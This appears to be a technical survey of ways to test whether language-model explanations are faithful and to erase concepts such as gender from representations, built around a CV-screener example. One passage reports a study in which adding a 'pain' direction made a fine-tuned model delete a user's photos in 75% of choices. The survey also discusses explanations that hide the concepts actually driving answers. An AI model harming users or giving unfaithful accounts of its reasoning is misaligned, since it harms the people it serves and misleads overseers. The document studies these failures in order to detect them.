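Wang and colleagues varied the autoencoders within a model. For Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders with more features or fewer active features gave scores that correlated above 0.8 across questions. This is good evidence that the score doesn't just reflect one autoencoder's settings. But it doesn't show that scores can be compared across models, because the correlation would stay high even if one autoencoder halved every score.

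The same difficulty arises when comparing layers. In Llama, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, and Wang and colleagues describe the model's faithfulness as concentrated in a few layers. An autoencoder that captured less of the relevant information at some layers would produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues predict that pruning or editing the few high-scoring layers should do disproportionate harm to models like Llama, and testing this could help to settle which explanation is right.

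### What a null result for a pain direction would leave open

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 language models. They averaged the representations of sentences about five kinds of pain, including grief and humiliation, and subtracted the average for five kinds of control sentence, including fear and anger. They then projected out the main directions in which the control sentences varied.

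A fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photos and a switch connected to nothing. It chose to delete the photos 75% of the time when the researchers added this direction, 13% when they added a random direction of the same length, and 0% when they added nothing.

This shows what the direction can do when a researcher adds it, but not whether the model normally relies on it. Suppose a tester projected the direction out and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Several explanations would remain possible:

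- The model does not use a representation of pain for this behaviour.
- The behaviour had no room to change. Without the added direction, the two larger models tested chose a harmful button in at most 5% of first choices, so removal could hardly reduce the rate. Even after conversations in which the user insulted or manipulated the model, which activate the direction, it chose to delete the photos in none of 560 first choices.
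- The model used a related direction. The pain direction's average cosine similarity is 0.38 with sadness, 0.21 with negative emotion and 0.12 with fear. Projecting it out would therefore leave about 86%, 96% and 99% of the squared length of these directions.
- The direction covers only part of what the model represents about pain. Its similarity to fear and negative emotion is low by construction, because the researchers subtracted sentences about both. When they compared everything with neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Removing the direction would leave much of this common component.
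- The tester removed the direction in the wrong place. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted it at the layer where it best separated pain from the controls, but judged that layer too late for adding it to have an effect, so they added it earlier. Removal could come too late for the same reason, or miss copies at other tokens.
- The model used a nonlinear remnant, or other components compensated for the loss.

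The strong effect of adding the direction does not rule out the first explanation, because a large addition can activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Some of the effect is also not specific to pain. On five buttons that combined harm with a promise of relief, 22 of 100 random directions led Qwen 2.5 32B to choose harm at least as often as the pain direction did.

### Changing the concept in the input

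Luo and colleagues avoid erasing representations by editing the question, with a score adapted from Matton and colleagues. For each concept *c*, they compare its effect on the answer with how often the explanations cite it:

CE(c) = distance between the model's answers before and after the edit

EE(c) = share of explanations that cite c as a reason

The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each answer. In the nursing example from Matton and colleagues, swapping the genders raised the first candidate's share of GPT-3.5's choices from 26% to 70%, so gender has a CE of (0.44 + 0.44)/2 = 0.44. Its EE is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE.

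Luo and colleagues also classify individual concepts as hidden or unsound. They convert CE and EE to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value is above or below the average for the same question. A concept is hidden if its CE z-score is more than 1 above its EE z-score, and unsound if its EE z-score is more than 1 above its CE z-score. On 100 questions designed to elicit social bias, they found 12 hidden and 25 unsound concepts for Qwen3.5-27B. NeuroFaith cannot find hidden concepts because it tests only the concepts that an explanation names.

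Because z-scores are relative, these labels do not show how much a concept affects the answer. If the effects of three concepts are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, the largest has a z-score of about 1.4, and it would have the same z-score if all three effects were ten times larger. A concept can therefore count as hidden even if it barely changes the answer.

Random variation also produces apparent effects. Luo and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a question. If a model chooses between two answers at random, two sets of 30 responses will differ by about 0.10 on average, even if the edit changed nothing that matters. Because the distance can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out when averaged over many questions.

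The edits can also be incomplete. They are made by a second language model, which often confused the two people in a question until Luo and colleagues labelled them "Person 1" and "Person 2". If it changes a candidate's pronouns but overlooks a mention of a women's football team, the team remains as a hidden proxy for gender. The method also treats concepts as independent. If a degree and a work history would each be enough to get a candidate an interview, changing either one alone has no effect, so both look irrelevant.

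Luo and colleagues also use removal to make explanations more faithful. They delete from the question every concept that the explanation does not cite, ask again, and return the new answer. This reduced the number of hidden concepts for Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6. It did not help with Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different concepts each time it answered, so its new explanation no longer cited some of the concepts left in the question.

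Another score they use needs no removal at all. It asks whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

On questions where the user hinted at the answer, the gain was −0.083 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.190 for Gemma-4-12B, so the explanations made the predictions worse. Even a positive gain would not prove that an explanation is faithful. The explanation "too little experience" could help predict which women a screener rejects even if the screener accepts men with equally little experience.

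### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue against deletion scores for image classifiers because deletion can remove a concept incompletely, damage other information, and produce unfamiliar representations. The last weakness can be exploited. Earlier researchers hid a model's use of undesirable features on realistic inputs from explanation methods by changing how the model behaved on unrealistic ones.

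Their own measure, SURF, leaves the representation unchanged. It uses the explanation to rebuild the classifier's output and measures the error. The explanation has to supply a set of concepts for each class *i*, and a weight α for each concept. The rebuilt score for the class is

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik s_ik

where *s_ik* is how strongly concept *k* is present in the representation. After a softmax, the error is half the sum of the absolute differences from the classifier's own probabilities, averaged over images, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

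To test such measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations of known quality. The best one used the classifier's own final-layer weights. For the worse ones, they randomised the importance of each concept, and then the concepts as well. The table compares SURF with the measures from two earlier explanation methods, ICE and C-SHAP.

| Error by explanation | SURF | ICE | C-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
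| Random importance | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's error increased at each step. ICE and C-SHAP ignore importance, so randomising it made no difference to either. C-SHAP, which also trains a small neural network to rebuild the representation, rated the completely random explanation as the most faithful.

When Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven explanation methods on a set of object photographs, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. CRAFT, an earlier method, had an error of 0.878, about the same as a random explanation. Yet CRAFT had a fairly good deletion score of 0.752 on ImageNet in tests by Bhusal and colleagues. The two studies used different images and classifiers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a good deletion score does not guarantee that the concepts and their weights account for the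 output.

SURF works only at a classifier's final layer, where the output is a weighted sum. Most erasure tests on language models take place at earlier layers, which Kumar and Ahuja leave to future work.

A correlated feature can also make SURF's results misleading. Suppose a screener's score depends only on whether a candidate is a nurse, and in the test data every nurse is a woman and everyone else is a man. An explanation that names only gender would be enough to rebuild every score perfectly. SURF also cannot check the claim that gender played no part in a decision, because a denial supplies no concepts or weights from which to rebuild the score.

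## Guarantees that would support a verdict

If the CV screener's answers stay the same after an eraser removes gender, either gender played no part or the model inferred it from something the eraser left behind. A guarantee about the eraser could rule out the second possibility. Different guarantees support different conclusions, and even full statistical independence from gender is sometimes too weak.

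### Independence at a single token

Suppose the screener handles nursing and engineering vacancies. Let *u* be +1 for a nursing vacancy and −1 for an engineering one, and let *c* be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The two variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. An eraser leaves only the product *uc* in the last token's representation, which is +1 if the candidate's gender is the more usual one for the job.

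For women, *uc* equals *u*, and for men it equals −*u*. In both groups it is +1 half of the time, so no reader can use it to predict gender better than by guessing. But another token, the job title, still contains *u*, and *u* × *uc* = *u*²*c* = *c*, so a later layer that combines the two tokens can recover everyone's gender.

If *s* is the site that the tester edits and *w* is everything else the later layers receive, the total information they have about the concept is

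I(s, w; c) = I(w; c) + I(s; c | w)

In the example, the job title contains no information about gender, so the first term is 0. Someone who already knows *u* can read gender off *uc*, so the second term is 1 bit. Both terms must be zero for the later layers to have no access to the concept, and independence at one site does not guarantee that either is zero.

When Simai and colleagues edited language models' representations, they changed only the last token's final state, because attention to unedited tokens partly undid edits in earlier layers.

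Independence also depends on the mix of inputs. If 90% of the vacancies are in nursing, 90% of the candidates with *uc* = +1 are women. An eraser that removes all gender information on balanced data can therefore leak gender on other data.

### Groups and individual decisions

Now suppose the tester can edit everything the later layers receive. The full representation is (*u*, *c*, *uc*), and the screener accepts an applicant if the third coordinate is positive, so it accepts women for nursing and men for engineering and rejects everyone else. The eraser sets the first two coordinates to zero. The remaining coordinate is independent of gender, and the screener's decisions do not change.

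The tester can correctly conclude that men and women get a yes equally often in this data. But the explanation was that gender played no part in one woman's rejection, and swapping her gender would reverse that decision.

A claim about individual decisions needs an eraser that gives inputs the same erased representation if they differ only in the concept. Let *r_w* and *r_m* be the representations of two such CVs, across all tokens. If *g(r_w)* = *g(r_m)*, and erasure leaves the output of each CV unchanged, then

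B(r_w) = B(g(r_w)) = B(g(r_m)) = B(r_m)

so swapping the candidate's gender would not have changed the answer. The eraser in the example fails this requirement, because for a nursing vacancy it returns (0, 0, 1) for a woman and (0, 0, −1) for a man.

The equalities need not be exact, because

|B(r_w) − B(r_m)| ≤ |B(r_w) − B(g(r_w))| + |B(g(r_w)) − B(g(r_m))| + |B(g(r_m)) − B(r_m)|

If erasure changes each CV's chance of a yes by at most 1 percentage point, and the chances for the two erased versions differ by at most 2 points, then gender accounts for at most 4 points. The tester can measure gender's effect directly for matched CVs. When gender cues are too scattered to edit, the tester has to assume that the eraser works as well as it did on the matched CVs.

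This guarantee is a property of the eraser, so it holds for any mix of candidates. The eraser can also keep information about the candidate's job, because a narrow swap doesn't change the job. This avoids the conflict between erasing gender overall and erasing it within each job.

Guardedness against a stated class of readers can support the weaker conclusion about groups, provided the class contains every reader that runs the model's later layers and then predicts gender from their output. If none of these readers does better than guessing, the output after erasure doesn't help predict gender. If erasure also left the output unchanged, the original output doesn't help either. A reasonable check is to train a copy of the later layers to predict gender from the erased representations. A failure to learn would not prove guardedness, because training produces one reader from the class, not necessarily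 the best one.

### How much information perfect erasure can keep

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) calculated, in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, how much of a representation can survive if nothing about the concept does. They call the representation *X*, the concept *A* and the erased representation *Z* = *f(X)*. The eraser *f* has access to *X* but not to *A*. Erasure is perfect if the mutual information I(Z; A) is zero, and in that case

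I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *A*. The bound comes from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X)

The first term on the right is zero because erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the eraser uses only *X*, so *Z* gives no further information about *A* once *X* is known. The remaining term can't exceed H(X | A), and it reaches this limit if *Z* and *A* together determine *X*.

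For the representation (*u*, *c*), H(X) is 2 bits and the bound is 1 bit. Keeping only *u* or only *uc* reaches the bound. In general, if a representation fully reveals gender and half of the candidates are women, the bound is H(X) minus 1 bit, so perfect erasure need not destroy more than the concept. An eraser that keeps more than the bound must leak at least the excess. For example, keeping 1.5 bits of (*u*, *c*) leaks at least half a bit about gender.

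Chowdhury and colleagues also construct erasers that reach the bound, which they call perfect erasure functions. Suppose women's CVs have representation *x*₁ in 70% of cases and *x*₂ in 30%, while men's have *x*₃ in 30% and *x*₄ in 70%. The eraser sends *x*₁ and *x*₄ to *z*₁, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ to *z*₂. Both groups are then split 70:30 between *z*₁ and *z*₂, so *Z* contains no information about gender. Anyone who knows both *Z* and the gender can still recover the original representation. A perfect eraser exists whenever the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order.

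If the men's CVs are split 50:50 instead, no such matching exists, and the eraser has to randomize some outputs. It can send *x*₃ to *z*₁, and both *x*₂ and *x*₄ to *z*₂. It then sends *x*₁ to *z*₁ with probability 5/7 and to *z*₂ otherwise, so that women are also split 50:50. Erasure is still perfect, but *Z* keeps about 0.70 bits, compared with a bound of 0.94.

These results assume finitely many possible representations, none of which occurs in more than one group. The second assumption fails for any CV that gives no clue to gender. Real representations also rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, which they acknowledge may be difficult with little data. In synthetic data with matching distributions, their eraser reached the bound. On word vectors and embeddings of online comments, it leaked less than earlier methods but no longer had a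 guarantee.

The bound measures the amount of information in bits, regardless of what the information means. If all representations within each group are equally likely, any one-to-one matching between the groups gives perfect erasure. An eraser could therefore pair an experienced nurse with an inexperienced engineer. A new classifier could learn to use the result, but a frozen screener could not, so such an eraser would be useless for an erasure test.

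### Obliviator and the cost of nonlinear protection

Unlike kernel erasers, Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, is designed to remove all statistical dependence between the representation and the concept. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which finds smooth functions of the representation that vary with functions of the concept and sums the squared strengths of these relationships. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

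Each round of Obliviator has two steps. The first trains a small neural network to transform the representations so that their HSIC with the concept falls, while their HSIC with the original representations, and with the main task's labels if available, stays high. The second selects functions of the network's output that covary with the original representations but not with the concept. The values of these functions are the input to the next round.

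Because erasure is gradual, the researchers could measure how much task accuracy fell with each reduction in concept accuracy. In one experiment, they erased race from representations of tweets and tracked how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. They varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated. In the 80% column, for instance, 80% of happy tweets are in African-American English and 80% of sad tweets are in Standard American English.

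| Sentiment accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| After race accuracy falls to 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Protection lowers accuracy by less than 1 point when there is no correlation and by nearly 15 points when the correlation is strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute the increase to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. Some of the loss would be unavoidable even with a perfect estimate. A classifier whose answers are independent of dialect must answer "happy" equally often for both dialects, but the correct shares in the 80% data are 80% and 20%. Any single share is wrong by at least 60 points in total over the two groups, so no such classifier can be right more than 70% of the time on this data.

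The same paper shows that probes can miss information that erasure leaves behind. When the researchers erased gender in a single pass with a larger network, neural network probes scored at chance, but a support vector machine recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. The neural network probes reached similar accuracy after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been present in a form that was difficult for those probes to learn.

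Avitan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using Obliviator in erasure tests. Its output may have fewer dimensions than the original representation, so a tester can't simply insert it back into the model. In one Obliviator experiment on BERT, the partly erased representation had 3 dimensions instead of 768. Restoring all 768 would not be enough, because the later layers would also need each dimension to represent what it did before. MANCE and the projection in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* produce vectors in the original space, but neither comes with a proof of independence.

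### An autoencoder with a theorem

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a representation and rebuild it. The encoder *e* turns a representation *r* into a code *z* of 512 numbers, and the decoder *d* estimates *r* from *z* and the concept label *c*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between *z* and *c*. Because the decoder gets the concept separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

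Their theorem, introduced earlier, treats *r* as a one-to-one function *f(u, c)* of the concept and an independent remainder *u*. If the decoder reconstructs *r* exactly and *z* is independent of *c*, then

I(r; z) = H(r | c) = H(u)

The code therefore reaches the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved, so no other code independent of the concept can keep more. Simai and colleagues state the result for discrete variables. It applies to codes that meet both conditions, but does not guarantee that training will find one.

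They compared the autoencoder with Obliviator by erasing gender from representations of biographies and measuring how well a new probe could predict profession. Always guessing the most common profession would score about 30%. The Obliviator ranges run from versions without profession labels to versions with them, while the autoencoder used none.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
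|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Much of the loss measured with Obliviator therefore came from the method and not from nonlinear protection itself. According to Simai and colleagues, Obliviator keeps less because high HSIC with the original is not the same as high information about it. For example, shrinking a code towards zero lowers its HSIC but loses no information. Obliviator rescales its codes to prevent this, but they argue that this is only a partial remedy.

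### Testing the theorem on the uc example

For the earlier representation (*u*, *c*), the code *z* = *u* satisfies both conditions of the theorem, but so does *z* = *uc*. The product *uc* is independent of gender, and a decoder that knows *c* can multiply by *c* to recover *u*.

They differ when a researcher uses the decoder for steering, which means decoding with a different concept value to change only the concept. With *z* = *u*, decoding a woman's application for a nursing job as a man's gives a man's application for a nursing job. With *z* = *uc*, the decoder multiplies *z* by −*c* instead of *c* and gets −*u*, so the result is a man's application for an engineering job.

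Simai and colleagues rule this out by also assuming that any relabelling that changes the values of *u* changes their probabilities. This example violates that assumption, because swapping nursing and engineering leaves the probabilities unchanged. If 60% of vacancies were in nursing, *uc* would be +1 for 60% of women and 40% of men. It would then depend on gender, and only *u* (or −*u*, which carries the same information) would satisfy the conditions.

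The assumption, which they call mild, holds for discrete values if every value has a different probability. No continuous distribution satisfies it, because two equally likely ranges of values can always be swapped. Their simulation drew *u* from a normal distribution, which is symmetric, yet steering still worked, with a squared error of 0.011 from the correct result, compared with 1.530 for making no change. Training evidently favoured the simpler code, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain why it did.

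The theorem also does not determine what the remainder is. Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and the representation contains only job and gender. Let the code record whether a person's gender is the more common one for their job category. This is true of 80% of women and 80% of men, so the code is independent of gender. Together, the code and gender determine the job. Every assumption holds, including the one about relabelling. But keeping a female nurse's code and changing her gender to male gives a man in another job. A screener that gives nurses an extra point would change its answer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it used gender.

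The independence assumption therefore applies to whatever the code treats as the remainder, which may not be what the tester wants to hold fixed. Simai and colleagues also gradually tied one of the three coordinates of *u* to the concept in their simulation. The code still hid the concept, and the information it lost was mainly about that coordinate. The steering error rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as the connection became complete.

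### Decoding every input with the same concept value

The decoder provides a way to put the erased representation back into the model. The tester encodes every representation and decodes it with one fixed concept value *c*₀, such as "man":

g(r) = d(e(r), c₀)

The result has the original number of dimensions. It depends only on the code, so if the code is independent of gender, so is the result. If steering is also exact, *g(r)* = *f(u, c₀)*. Inputs that differ only in the concept then get the same erased representation, and inputs that already have the value *c*₀ keep their original one. The later layers always receive a vector that a natural input could have produced, which avoids unfamiliar representations. The change in output is then exactly the effect of setting the concept to *c*₀.

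All this depends on which code the autoencoder learned. In the *uc* example, decoding everyone as a woman turns (*u*, *c*) into (*u*, 1) with one code and into (*uc*, 1) with the other.

| Screener's output | Uses gender? | Result with code *u* | Result with code *uc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | no | no change | changes for every man |
| *uc* | yes | changes for every man | no change |

With the code *uc*, both verdicts are wrong, although the code satisfies the theorem perfectly.

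In practice, decoding biographies with a fixed gender preserved profession well. After Simai and colleagues decoded all of BERT's representations as male, a new probe predicted profession with 79.96% accuracy, compared with 80.53% for the originals. Classifiers trained on the originals and then frozen also worked on the decoded representations. One identified 99.92% of the converted women as men, and another predicted profession with 78.20% accuracy. The frozen classifiers' scores are better evidence for an erasure test than a new probe's score, because a frozen classifier, like a frozen model, cannot adapt to the changed representations. At the strongest erasure, however, probes predicted profession from BERT's codes with only 72% to 74% accuracy, so the nearly complete preservation may come with weaker erasure.

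Replacing states with decoded ones did much more damage in a language model. When Simai and colleagues did this to the final states of Qwen2.5-7B as it generated text, its perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, so the text was unusable. Decoding with the original concept value did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more token positions, brought perplexity down to 10.9. In Llama-2-7B, replacement with gender as the concept raised perplexity from 2.28 to 8.97, and new probes still recovered the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 78.1% before.

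A tester should therefore compare *B(d(z, c₀))* with *B(d(z, c))* rather than with *B(r)*. Both versions have passed through the autoencoder, which cancels much of the reconstruction error. The comparison still misses any gender information that the model used but the autoencoder did not reproduce.

Simai and colleagues avoid the damage by keeping the original state and adding only the difference between the two decoded versions. In Llama-2-7B, this kept perplexity at 2.46. The method works well for steering, but it is not erasure, because everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce remains in the state.

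### What the theorems leave to the tester

The theorems are about whole populations, but a tester fits an eraser to a sample, so the erasure may not hold on new data. Simai and colleagues tested whether their codes were independent of race on tweets held out from training. They checked whether HSIC, a measure of dependence, was unusually high with the real race labels compared with 500 random shuffles of them. If the codes were truly independent of race, the test would reject independence by chance in about 1 sample in 20. For one set of tweets, it rejected independence in 0 of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of 20 samples of 2,000, and 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. Some dependence therefore remained, but it took thousands of tweets to detect.

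Accuracy also depended on the probe. On the same tweets, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% for always guessing the more common label. A much simpler method, which copies the labels of the nearest examples, reached 57.3%. Even for a single probe, accuracy measured on 2,400 examples has a standard error of about 1 point, so a result at chance can't exclude a leak of 1 or 2 points.

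Purely random label errors do little harm in a large sample. They make the two labelled groups mixtures of the true groups in different proportions, and these mixtures can have the same distribution only if the true groups do.

Systematic labelling errors are more serious. Suppose an automatic labeller marks 20 of 100 women as men because their names are ambiguous, and labels all 100 men correctly. LEACE gives both labelled groups an average of 0 on some coordinate. If the 20 mislabelled women average 1, the 100 men must average −0.2 to bring their labelled group to 0. The other 80 women average 0, so women overall average 0.2. A gap of 0.4 therefore remains between the true groups, and a probe trained on the same labels isn't designed to detect it.

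Akbari and colleagues did not study the effect of noisy labels, but they warn that labels produced by AI models may contain errors. Labels can also measure something other than what they are named for. The "race" labels in the tweet data record dialect, not how the people who wrote the tweets identified themselves, so erasing the labelled concept shows at most whether a model used dialect.

**All tokens and layers.** The results on biographies for GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA used the average of all token representations in a text. The later layers of these models never receive that average, so erasing a concept from it does not test how erasure affects the model.

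In principle, erasing at one layer is enough if the eraser makes all the token representations jointly independent of the concept, because the later layers have no other input. But for a CV of 500 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the eraser would have to handle about two million numbers at once. If the model writes more than one token, the eraser must also cover each new token, since earlier layers can copy gender into it from the unedited CV. Concept scrubbing erases at every layer, but it guarantees only linear guardedness at each one.

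### What a tester can claim

With a weaker guarantee, a tester can still make a narrower claim. After a null result with LEACE at one token, the tester could say that removing linear gender information from the last token at layer 10 did not change the screener's answers on the 5,000 CVs tested. This doesn't show that gender played no part. The tester should also report how much gender information a nonlinear probe or a retrained copy of the later layers could recover, and how large an effect had to be for the test to detect it. Matched CVs can help estimate that size if swapping gender is known to change the screener's decisions on them.

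A weak eraser can support the opposite verdict, that gender mattered, as long as it keeps all other information in a form that the frozen layers use in the same way as before. An eraser that turned *u* into −*u* would lose no information, but it would reverse every answer of a screener that uses only *u*. If the tester can't show that the eraser meets this condition, they can conclude only that the edit changed the answers. One check is to apply the eraser to a classifier known not to use gender and see whether its answers change. With a fixed-value decoder, the tester can also confirm that candidates who already have the fixed value get the same answers as before.

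In the table, the first six guarantees concern unchanged answers and the last concerns changed ones.

| Guarantee | Conclusion it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | The model did not need this direction to give the same answers. | Other directions, nonlinear remnants and other tokens |
| Linear guardedness | The model did not need the linear information about the concept at this site. | Nonlinear remnants and other tokens |
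| Guardedness against a class that contains the model's later layers | If the guarantee covers all tokens, the answers do not help readers in the class to predict the concept in this data. | Better readers that training did not find, and effects on individuals that cancel out across the group |
| Independence at one site | The model did not need anything at this site that reveals the concept by itself. | Combinations with other tokens, as with *u* and *uc* |
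| Independence given everything else the model sees | The site adds nothing about the concept. If everything else is also independent of it, the answers are unrelated to the concept in this data. | Effects on individuals that cancel out across the group, and data with a different mix of inputs |
| Same erased representation for inputs that differ only in the concept | Changing only the concept would not have changed these answers. | Whether the tester has correctly decided what else should change with the concept |
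| Everything else preserved in a form the later layers can use | If the answers change, the model's output depended on the concept. | The size of the effect, if erasure was incomplete |
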